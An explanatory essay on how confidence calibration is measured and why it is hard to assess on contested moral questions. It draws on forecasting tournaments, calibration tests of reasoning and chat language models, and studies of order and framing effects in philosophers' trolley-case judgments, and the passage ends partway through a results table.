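# Reasoning ability and calibration on contested moral questions

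## What calibration means when no one can check the answer

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of those answers are right. Psychologists have studied calibration since at least the 1970s, mostly with quiz questions and forecasts, and computer scientists now measure it in language models. People also hold moral opinions with different degrees of confidence. They may be certain that abortion is permissible, or fairly sure that the death penalty is wrong, and a language model will put a number on its confidence in such a view if a user asks. It is hard to find out whether better reasoners, human or artificial, are also better calibrated on moral questions, because many of these questions are contested. Informed, careful people continue to disagree about them, so there are no agreed answers to check against.

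Calibration is a property of a set of opinions. Suppose Ruth is 95% sure that it is wrong to kill animals for food. Even if someone could prove her wrong, that would not show that 95% was too high, because a person who is 95% sure should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Her calibration depends on all the moral claims she holds with about 95% confidence. If only 70% of them are true, she is overconfident.

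### The measures, with an example

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use two standard measures. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the result is positive:

overconfidence = conf − acc

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. With N answers in all, and nₘ of them in band m:

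ECE = (1/N) × Σₘ nₘ × |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose that Ruth answers ten quiz questions and gives her confidence each time.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points too high |
| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 20 points too low |

Ruth's average confidence is 75% and her accuracy is 70%, so she is overconfident by 5 points. Her ECE is half of 30 plus half of 20, or 25 points. The two measures differ because her errors are in opposite directions and mostly cancel when accuracy is subtracted from confidence, while ECE counts both. Ten answers are also far too few to judge Ruth's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person would get three or fewer right out of five 90% answers about one time in twelve, by chance.

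Good calibration does not require much knowledge. If half the statements in a list are true, an agent that answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its answers are useless. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, separate calibration from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to what turns out true than to what turns out false. The agent that always says 50% has no discrimination. The Brier score, the average squared difference between probability and outcome, rewards both qualities, and lower is better. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a guesser who always says 25% and is right a quarter of the time would score 0.1875. Five of the fifteen language models in the comparison scored worse.

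*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares people and language models on which patient should receive a kidney, with a coin flip among the options. The models expressed indecision far less often than the people did. But a firm choice can come with weak confidence, because choices also depend on the stakes. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a gynaecologist who is 70% sure that a twelve-week fetus lacks the moral status that would make an abortion wrong. Theisen sets the moral cost of performing the abortion at 100 if the fetus has that status, and the moral cost of refusing at 40 if it does not. The expected cost of performing it is then 30% of 100, or 30, and the expected cost of refusing is 70% of 40, or 28. A doctor who minimises expected moral cost therefore refuses, even though she thinks the fetus probably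 lacks that status. If the 40 were 50, the expected cost of refusing would be 35 and she would perform the abortion. Her confidence is 70% in both cases, so no one could infer it from her decision alone.

Calibration also differs from humility. A modest person who is right 80% of the time but always says 60% is underconfident by 20 points, and a listener who takes her at her word will ignore good advice. Strength of feeling can also be a misleading guide to confidence. *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (Lenman, 2003) reviews a paper by the philosopher Michael Smith that distinguishes certitude (how sure a person is), robustness (how stable her confidence is under new information) and importance. Ruth might be 95% sure that eating meat is slightly wrong, or only 50% sure that it is gravely wrong. A survey that asks how strongly she objects to meat will confuse how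 sure she is with how wrong she thinks it is.

### Why moral questions resist the ordinary test

The ordinary test needs someone to mark the answers. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes how outsiders check answers in other fields. A driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the mechanic got the car to start. Few outsiders can judge a result in particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls fields with neither kind of check "cognitive islands" and suggests, without trying to prove it, that morality is among the most likely candidates, because an immoral person would not recognise good moral advice and no other field seems to depend on moral results. According to the hosts of the podcast biounethical, the philosopher Sarah McGrath sees nothing especially suspect in the idea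 of moral expertise but thinks that moral experts are unusually hard to identify.

Some of what goes into a moral opinion can be checked. Ruth's view may rest partly on beliefs about how much animals suffer on farms, and evidence bears on those beliefs. Theisen and a colleague asked 402 people about eight moral scenarios each and found that doubt about the facts and doubt about the values formed separate dimensions, although changing one also moved the other a little. A researcher could in principle score Ruth on the facts, but there is no answer key for how to weigh an animal's life against a human's dinner.

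Ruth can't tell by introspection whether she is calibrated, either. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) points out that anyone whose confidence obeys the rules of probability must expect to be calibrated, because the share of truths she expects in a set of claims equals her average confidence in them. If Ruth is 95% sure of each of twenty moral claims, she expects nineteen to be true, even if she is badly calibrated.

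Dorst's main argument is that even when the answers are known, poor calibration need not mean poor reasoning. Suppose someone draws one coin from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it 100 times. Before seeing any result, a rational person is 60% confident of heads on each toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so she is certain to be miscalibrated. This happens because the claims are either all true or all false, and moral opinions are often linked in a similar way. Ruth's views on meat, leather and animal experiments may all depend on one belief about the moral standing of animals. Dorst also shows that a tester can make any rational person look overconfident by removing the true claims from the test. Researchers who study contested questions don't rig their tests that way, but they leave out easy questions, such as whether it is wrong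 to torture a cat for fun. A person's record on the remaining questions could look poor even if her reasoning is sound.

A model can appear less calibrated when the answer key is less certain. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) checks models' scoring decisions in educational assessment against the majority vote of human annotators. One model, Claude Haiku, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.051 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Part of that rise may not reflect poor calibration, since doubt is the right response to an answer on which trained annotators disagree. Only a tenth of the decisions in the study were split, whereas such disagreement is normal on contested moral questions.

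### Substitute tests

Researchers therefore use substitute tests, measures that take the place of accuracy when no answer key exists.

One test is whether an agent's judgments stay the same under irrelevant changes. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order in which cases appear, and a framing effect is a change caused by wording that leaves the described facts the same. Suppose Ruth condemns an act when she reads about it first and excuses it when she reads about it second. If the question has one right answer and the order is irrelevant to it, at least one of her judgments is wrong. Under the same conditions, an agent that reverses its yes-or-no verdict in 14% of such pairs must be wrong in at least 7% of its answers, so average confidence above 93% would be overconfidence.

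A fanatic would pass a consistency test, because consistent moral views can still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) shows that a model can become more consistent while its bias toward the narrator of a story barely changes. Before training in moral argument, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs of ambiguous dilemmas. Training reduced this to 6.6%, and putting arbitrary examples in the prompt, without any training, reduced it to 4.3%. On a separate test that told each conflict from both sides, the trained model sided with the narrator both times in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), which covers eight models and 1,000 cases, also accepts that this kind of test is better at exposing failure than at certifying success.

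Another substitute for checking the answer is to check whether people act on their principles. If Ruth says she is 95% sure that eating meat is wrong and then orders lamb, she may be overstating her confidence or she may lack willpower, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Someone who does live by her principle may still have the wrong principle. The same problem arises when researchers compare a language model's verdicts with a moral theory the model has adopted, so *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) treats coherent use of a framework separately from the choice of framework. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), holding models to a single ethical framework lowered their accuracy on labelled moral scenarios by 7 percentage points.

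Disagreement among competent judges bears on accuracy more directly, since people who contradict each other cannot all be right. It does not show who is wrong, and agreement can rest on a shared mistake. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, asks how much a person should worry that many others reject her moral views. McGrath argues that on controversial matters we have no reason to think we are less likely to err than those who disagree with us. Sherman objects that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality do have such a reason. If Sherman is right, simply counting how many people disagree will make some people look more overconfident than they are. But deciding who has the epistemic advantage takes moral judgment, so Nguyen's problem arises again.

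The last substitute compares an agent's confidence with the spread of human opinion. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to an action with the share of people who chose it, and heavily penalizes models that are nearly sure of something people rejected. Models that agreed more often with people's choice of action did not always match the proportions well. The measure is convenient because surveys are plentiful, but it is limited because most people can be wrong.

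### What there is to be right about

The value of each substitute depends on what moral claims are. A moral realist holds that they are true or false whatever anyone thinks. On that view, Ruth's 95% means what it would mean in a quiz, though no one can mark her answer. All four substitutes still provide some indirect evidence. The spread of opinion provides the least, because 60% of people accepting a claim does not give it a 60% chance of being true.

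For a cultural relativist, moral truth depends on the values that a culture accepts. A good survey of Ruth's own society is then almost an answer key, and disagreement with other societies is little reason to doubt her judgments. For an individual relativist, moral truth depends on each person's own values. Ruth can then learn very little from her neighbours' opinions, but she can learn a good deal from how stable her views are and how well her conduct fits her principles, since both are evidence of what she values.

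Expressivists have the hardest time explaining Ruth's 95% confidence. They hold that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe facts, so it is unclear what she could be 95% sure of. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor answers by linking wrongness to blame. Roughly, how wrong Ruth thinks meat-eating is corresponds to how severely she would blame people for it, and how sure she is that it is wrong corresponds to how firmly she plans to blame them. This explains confidence but leaves open what would count as error. Beddor quotes Simon Blackburn's older suggestion that to admit I might be mistaken is to admit that my opinion may come from defects of information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination or coherence. Calibration could then be the match between confidence and the chance that an opinion would survive correcting those defects. Stability and consistency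 would still be relevant, and disagreement would matter when the other side is better informed. Critics reply that a person can coherently wonder whether even an opinion that survived every correction might be wrong, and Beddor agrees.

In two studies, Theisen asked lay people what they were uncertain about when they felt unsure of a moral question. Few had objective moral facts in mind. In the second study, more than two-thirds of the answers were relativist, concerning the person's own values or those of their culture. So a participant who reports being 95% sure of a moral judgment may mean that she is sure of her own values.

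### Stated and sampled confidence

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in two ways. Stated confidence is the probability or rating that the model reports for its own answer. Sampled confidence is how often the model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, since its output varies from run to run. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) takes a main answer and K further answers, and defines sampled confidence as the share of all K + 1 answers that match the main one. If a model says "permissible" in seven runs out of ten, its sampled confidence in that answer is 70%. Researchers cannot do this with people, because people remember their earlier answers.

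The two figures often differ, and results conflict on which is better for questions with known answers. According to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling separates right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence but takes about ten times as much computation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds a slight edge for sampling on hard science questions, but with only 50 questions the difference could be chance. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found that stated confidence did clearly better on 100 trivia questions. They drew only three extra answers per question, so their sampling scale was coarse, which may explain part of the conflict.

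Each measure has a defect that matters more when no one can check the answers. Stated confidence depends on how the question is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers in equivalent words, the figures moved by 4 to 8 points on average. A model can also state a confidence level without taking a position. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports that a small model gave a numerical rating in all 31 of its answers to moral dilemmas, including those in which it never chose a side and so had no position for the rating to be right or wrong about. Sampled confidence avoids that problem, but a model can repeat a mistake. One of Meyer and colleagues' models made nine errors, and for four of them every extra answer repeated the error.

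Models often repeat their answers to moral questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave healthcare cases to 19 model configurations ten times each and asked for ratings on five- or seven-point scales. The median share of the most common rating was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. These figures show that the models have settled tendencies, but they don't show whether 84% is too high.

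### Three things that "better reasoning" can mean

Reasoning ability is skill at drawing inferences and weighing evidence, but studies of it vary three things. Some compare people by intelligence, as measured by cognitive tests, or models by general capability. Others look at training, such as a doctorate in philosophy. A few vary only how much thinking goes into one question, by giving people more time or by turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering.

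The evidence is better for some of these than for others. Researchers can't randomly assign intelligence, and people who choose to study ethics differed from other people before they began. Thinking time is easy to vary in an experiment, but the results may be weak evidence about lasting ability. Comparisons between models often fail to separate these factors. Michael and colleagues compared five models marketed as reasoning models with six ordinary chat models, some of them much smaller, and told both groups to reason step by step on most of the questions. Any difference between the groups could come from training or size as well as from longer thinking.

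Better reasoning in any of these senses could also raise accuracy but make calibration worse. Suppose a course in ethics raises a student's accuracy from 60% to 70% and her confidence from 65% to 85%. Her overconfidence has tripled, from 5 points to 15. On contested moral questions, a researcher would see only the rise in confidence.

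## Forecasters and language models on questions with known answers

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether better reasoners are also better calibrated. Much of the evidence on people comes from forecasting tournaments, in which participants assign probabilities to future events and researchers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published a long-term survey of political experts, who had estimated the chances of events up to five years ahead. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that these experts were persistently overconfident, and that people forecasting outside their own field did no worse than those inside it. Tetlock found that "foxes", who drew on many ideas, were less prone to overconfidence than "hedgehogs", who relied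 on one big theory.

### The tournaments

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, began a forecasting tournament among five university research groups. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues ran one of the groups, the Good Judgment Project. Its forecasts were so much better that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups after two years.

IARPA chose the questions, 199 of them in the first two years. One asked whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. The wording specified in advance what would count as an answer. For example, a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 flu in China defined "significant" as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Forecasters could change their probabilities until a question closed, and they saw their Brier scores throughout. The tournament's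 version of the score ran from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Before each season, they took tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge. The table gives each factor's correlation with accuracy, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

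| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intelligence (tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

More intelligent participants tended to be better forecasters, but the correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences in accuracy. The link might be stronger in the general population, because everyone in the tournament had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants averaged 2.10 on a three-item test of resisting tempting wrong answers, almost the same as students at MIT. With practice, the correlation between accuracy and scores on a pattern-recognition test also fell, from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50.

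Actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh evidence without undue bias from one's prior beliefs, was only weakly linked with accuracy, though it seems the quality most likely to help on moral questions. Two related measures of thinking style had no significant link with accuracy. The researchers measured actively open-minded thinking by asking people to rate themselves on seven statements, so closed-minded people who considered themselves open-minded could have scored highly.

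Updating forecasts frequently has the largest correlation in the table, partly because the people who did so were using later information. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. The effects of training and teamwork are the easiest to interpret because the researchers assigned both at random.

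### Accuracy and calibration in forecasters

A better Brier score does not always mean better calibration. The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

For N forecasts, of which nₖ share the probability fₖ, the formula is:

Brier score = (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σₖ nₖ(oₖ − o)² + o(1 − o)

Here oₖ is the share of events in group k that happened, and o is the share across all N forecasts. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened. Resolution measures discrimination, and variability depends only on the questions.

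Suppose Ruth makes 100 forecasts, half at 80% and half at 20%. The events she calls 80% likely happen 70% of the time, and those she calls 20% likely happen 30% of the time. Her calibration error is 0.01, her resolution is 0.04 and the variability is 0.25, so her score is 0.22 (on the version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1). If she says 70% and 30% instead, her calibration error falls to zero, but her score only improves to 0.21. Now suppose she keeps saying 80% and 20% but learns a great deal about politics, so that the events she calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time and those she calls 20% likely happen 10% of the time. Her score improves to 0.10, although her calibration error is still 0.01, because she is now as underconfident as she was overconfident before.

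The link between intelligence and accuracy could therefore come largely from resolution. The 2015 analysis can't separate resolution from calibration because it used whole Brier scores. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) did separate them for training and teamwork. The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Training improved calibration in both years, but the statistical evidence that it improved resolution was much stronger.

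The researchers also took the best 2% of forecasters from the first year, called them "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. In the second year they were better calibrated than trained forecasters in ordinary teams, though much of their accuracy came from better resolution. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for the trained forecasters.

The forecasters as a whole were well calibrated. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts from three years of the tournament and found that forecasters were overconfident by only 3 percentage points on average. Those who were trained and worked in teams were overconfident by 1 point. Confidence also rose at about the same rate as accuracy when new information came in. By contrast, in a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp, psychologists who learned more about a patient's life became more confident in their diagnoses without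 a matching gain in accuracy.

Calibration was worst when people claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made early in the forecasting period, and about 90% of the time when made near the end. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people failing to update their forecasts.

A surprise could give even good forecasters a bad score. One question asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, in line with how often such events had happened, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, but the teams' low estimates may have been reasonable.

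### The life-expectancy test for language models

Michael and colleagues tested eleven language models on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by 9 points.

On most tests, harder questions also differ in subject. To vary difficulty alone, the researchers designed a test called LifeEval, which works as follows:

1. The researchers tell the model a person's sex and the age that person has already reached, for example a man who has lived to at least 25.
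2. The model guesses the age at which he will die, say 78.
3. The model states the probability that its guess is within a set distance of the truth. The distance is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.
4. The researchers calculate the real probability from US government life tables. For "within 5 years of 78", they add up the chances that he will die at each age from 73 to 83.

The chance of dying at 80, for instance, is the chance of reaching 80 multiplied by the chance of then dying before 81. If those chances are 50% and 6%, the result is 3%. The researchers compare this calculated probability with the model's confidence, so the comparison doesn't depend on how long any one person happens to live. They also know that even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average, because lifespans vary.

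| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |

The scores are almost equal, so the reasoning models were better calibrated because they judged more accurately how good their guesses were, not because they guessed better. The correlation between stated confidence and the real probability of success was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models.

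The life tables are public, and some models had probably seen them in training, which may have helped them. The researchers used another model to check the written answers for signs of this. It found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of those from GPT-o3, and almost none of those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. All four are reasoning models. On the 692 Claude answers that showed no sign of the tables, the calibration error was 0.037. GPT-4o, a chat model, had an error of 0.084 on 706 such answers, with practically the same average score. Memory of the tables can't explain that difference, though the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

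### The hard-easy effect

In LifeEval, the models were also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect that psychologists have known in people since the 1970s. On the hardest questions, where the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

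Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, produced the same effect by asking people to guess ten strangers' weights from photographs. When a guess had to be within 3 pounds to count as right, people overestimated how many they had got right by 1.3 out of ten. When it had to be within 40 pounds, they underestimated by 1.9. This can happen even if people are neither vain nor timid, because they know only roughly how well they have done. Someone who got nearly everything right can hardly overestimate her score, so her errors will mostly be underestimates, while someone who got nearly everything wrong will mostly err by overestimating.

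Models differ greatly in how far they lower their confidence when questions get harder. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty on LifeEval. A value of 1 means, roughly, that confidence does not fall as questions get harder. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models 0.17. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, scored 0.996. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three older models on school, college and expert science questions and found that their confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does.

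How a researcher asks for a model's confidence also affects its calibration. On expert chemistry questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 48.5 points when Xu and colleagues asked for its confidence alongside each answer, and 16.1 points when they asked it only to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer. Models also stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy stayed about the same.

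Contested moral questions are probably hard, since even informed people disagree about them. If the hard-easy effect extends to morality, people and models will be overconfident about these questions and underconfident about obvious ones. Nobody can confirm this directly without known correct answers.

### Whether reasoning models are better calibrated in general

The advantage of reasoning models is much less consistent on the other question sets. These averages come from Michael and colleagues' figures for each model.

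| Questions | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, chat | ECE, reasoning | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Science quiz | 97% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Reading comprehension | 97% | 92% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Law-school logic puzzles | 75% | 45% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Judging ready-made answers | 52% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Only the logic puzzles show a large gap in calibration, and accuracy on them also differs greatly. Three reasoning models solved at least 95% of the puzzles and had calibration errors between 0.01 and 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, did equally well, with an error of 0.04. The two Claude reasoning models solved fewer than half and had errors of 0.33 and 0.39, similar to some of the chat models. The better calibration may therefore simply reflect that the puzzles were easy for those models, in which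 case it would not help on questions that are hard for them.

In the last set, the researchers gave the models prepared answers, about half of them false, and asked how likely each was to be correct. A model that could not tell true from false should have averaged about 50%. GPT-o3 averaged 54%, but Claude Sonnet 4, another reasoning model, averaged 96%, the highest of all eleven. This was the only set on which the researchers did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models can also be underconfident. On reading comprehension, GPT-o3 was right 98% of the time but only 76% confident.

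A well-calibrated adviser should also know when to give no answer, since "I'm not sure" may be the best answer available on a contested moral question. The study can't show whether reasoning helps with that, because the researchers had no rule for scoring "maybe" or "I'm not sure" and left out 54 such responses.

All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have entered forecasting tournaments, and their results have improved quickly. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have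 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds several AI systems level with superforecasters, although the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024.

These scores measure relative accuracy, so they have the same limitation as whole Brier scores. Many of the leading bots also search the news and combine several models, which makes it hard to tell what reasoning contributes. The spring results from Metaculus include a cleaner comparison, because the platform ran many models with the same prompt. GPT-5.2 scored 8.62 with its reasoning setting on high and 6.47 without it (higher is better). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 8.94 and 6.20. Both models scored higher with more reasoning, but the differences are small compared with the margins of error.

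### Feedback as an explanation

Mellers and colleagues suggest that their forecasters were well calibrated because they repeatedly received clear feedback. Earlier studies had found good calibration in meteorologists predicting rain, expert bridge players predicting whether they would make a contract, and racetrack bettors. All of these people soon learn whether they were right. Moore and colleagues think such feedback may have been the most important thing Tetlock's experts lacked.

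The tournament can't prove this explanation because it had no group of forecasters who didn't see their scores. Tetlock's experts also had no training in probability or reward for accuracy. They forecast up to five years ahead, while tournament questions stayed open for a little over three months on average. Laboratory studies have found that feedback reduces overconfidence, but generally over no more than a few hours.

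Evidence on people who get poor feedback supports the explanation. Prims and Moore give the example of police officers, who become more confident with experience that they can spot a liar. An officer may wait years for a trial verdict, and the verdict may be weak evidence of whether the suspect lied when arrested. In one of Prims and Moore's own studies, older people guessed weights no better than younger people but were surer of their estimates. The correlation with age was only 0.16, and the pattern did not appear with every way of asking. Mellers and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which intelligence analysts, who often get no feedback on their forecasts, were more susceptible to framing effects than college students.

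Some of what helped the forecasters is available for moral questions too. Ruth could put numbers on her moral opinions, revisit them regularly and discuss them with people who will criticise her reasons. She could also take the 45-minute course, although earlier calibration training carried over only to a limited extent even from one kind of factual question to another. But her moral opinions can't be scored against outcomes. IARPA could define a significant outbreak of flu in advance, and by the end of 2012 everyone would know whether one had happened. There is no date on which Ruth will find out whether it is wrong to eat meat. She therefore can't learn from her errors as the forecasters did, and other people can't identify the best moral judges from their records, as Mellers and colleagues could with forecasters after only 25 questions had closed.

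Ruth does get reactions from other people, but as Prims and Moore point out, people who want to be liked tend to affirm what others already believe. If most of Ruth's friends are vegetarians, she may become surer every year that eating meat is wrong without hearing a new argument. Something similar may happen to language models, which developers train partly on human ratings of their answers. Michael and colleagues warn that this training could make models more overconfident if the raters prefer answers that sound sure. Developers can check ratings of logic puzzle answers against the solutions, but they can't do this for contested moral questions.

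## How order and wording change philosophers' moral judgments

Moral philosophers rarely find out whether their judgments were right, as forecasters soon do. But they have years of practice in moral argument, and by some measures they reason unusually well. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) cites one study in which philosophers were especially good at resisting tempting wrong answers to simple maths problems, and another in which philosophy graduate students were better than schoolteachers at weighing arguments and evidence. If skills like these make moral judgment more reliable, order and wording should affect philosophers' moral judgments less than other people's.

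Philosophers often test moral theories against their intuitions, or immediate judgments, about imaginary cases. Since the early 2000s, experimenters have found that lay people's intuitions depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as the order in which they read the cases. Many philosophers responded with the expertise defence, which holds that trained philosophers' judgments about cases resist irrelevant influences better than lay people's do. They argued that the public's poor intuitions about infinite sets, similarly, give us no reason to distrust mathematicians. Sceptics replied that philosophical training doesn't provide the kind of feedback that builds expertise in other fields.

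Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, distinguishes two versions of the defence. On the first, philosophers have better intuitions than other people. On the second, their intuitions are just as unreliable, but they use them better, for example by discarding doubtful ones before building a theory.

### The trolley cases and the 2012 study

Much of the evidence comes from the trolley cases. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the man. The usual justification is the Doctrine of the Double Effect, according to which it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. The harm in Push is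 a means because the man's body stops the boxcar, while the harm in Switch is a side effect because the rescue would work just as well if the side track were empty.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, asked philosophers, other academics and non-academics to rate how good or bad the act in each such case was, and varied the order of the cases. Among philosophers, 54% gave Switch and Push the same rating when Switch came first, and 73% did when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for academics in other fields, and 50% and 75% for philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics.

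Opinions about Switch change more easily than opinions about Push. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn flipping the switch as well, but people who have just approved of flipping the switch don't usually approve of the push. The researchers found that order also affected philosophers and others about equally in two other kinds of case. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one.

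The researchers also asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one person as a side effect of saving several. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous "Doctrine of the Double Effect"* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first answered "worse", the answer the doctrine implies, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of the drunk-driving cases also favoured the same answer, the gap grew to 70% against 28%. Among ethicists with doctorates, the figures were 62% and 29%.

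Schwitzgebel thinks philosophers' skill with these cases lies more in finding principles to justify judgments they have already made than in applying principles consistently. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the results, objected that working from judgments about cases to principles is a respectable way of doing ethics. Schwitzgebel answered that a principle chosen afterwards may still be true, but that it probably wasn't guiding the judgments if philosophers' endorsement of it depends so much on the order of the cases.

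### The 2015 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the second study to give philosophers every chance to resist the effects of order and wording. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields, and left out departments they had contacted before. Almost all the philosophers had doctorates, and 104 were professors who specialised in ethics.

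Each participant rated two trolley cases from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was always Switch, and the other was either Push or a new case, Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. The Doctrine of the Double Effect treats Push and Drop alike, because the victim's death is a means in both, but only Push involves physical contact.

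Participants then chose between two programmes for dealing with a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same programmes by how many people will die, so that under Program A 600 people die. On average each programme saves 200 people:

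Program A: 200 saved

Program B: ¼ × 800 + ¾ × 0 = 200 saved

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this kind of problem famous in 1981. People tend to choose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the risky one when they read about deaths.

The researchers told a random half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and to think about how they would respond if the case were described differently. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

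The wording had a large effect on everyone. These are the shares who chose the risky programme in the first disaster they read about:

| Wording | Philosophers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| How many will be saved | 32% | 43% |
| How many will die | 79% | 83% |

Changing the wording shifted choices by 47 points among philosophers and 40 points among the others, but the gap between the groups could be due to chance. Order also affected choices, which were closer to an even split when participants read a second disaster with the opposite wording, perhaps because some wanted to be consistent with their first answer.

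In the trolley cases, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when Switch came first and 4.2 when it came second. Since 4 means "neither good nor bad", the average rating went from slightly good to slightly bad. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. The next table gives the share of participants who rated both of their trolley cases the same.

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
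|---|---|---|
| All participants, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| All participants, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Ethics specialists, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

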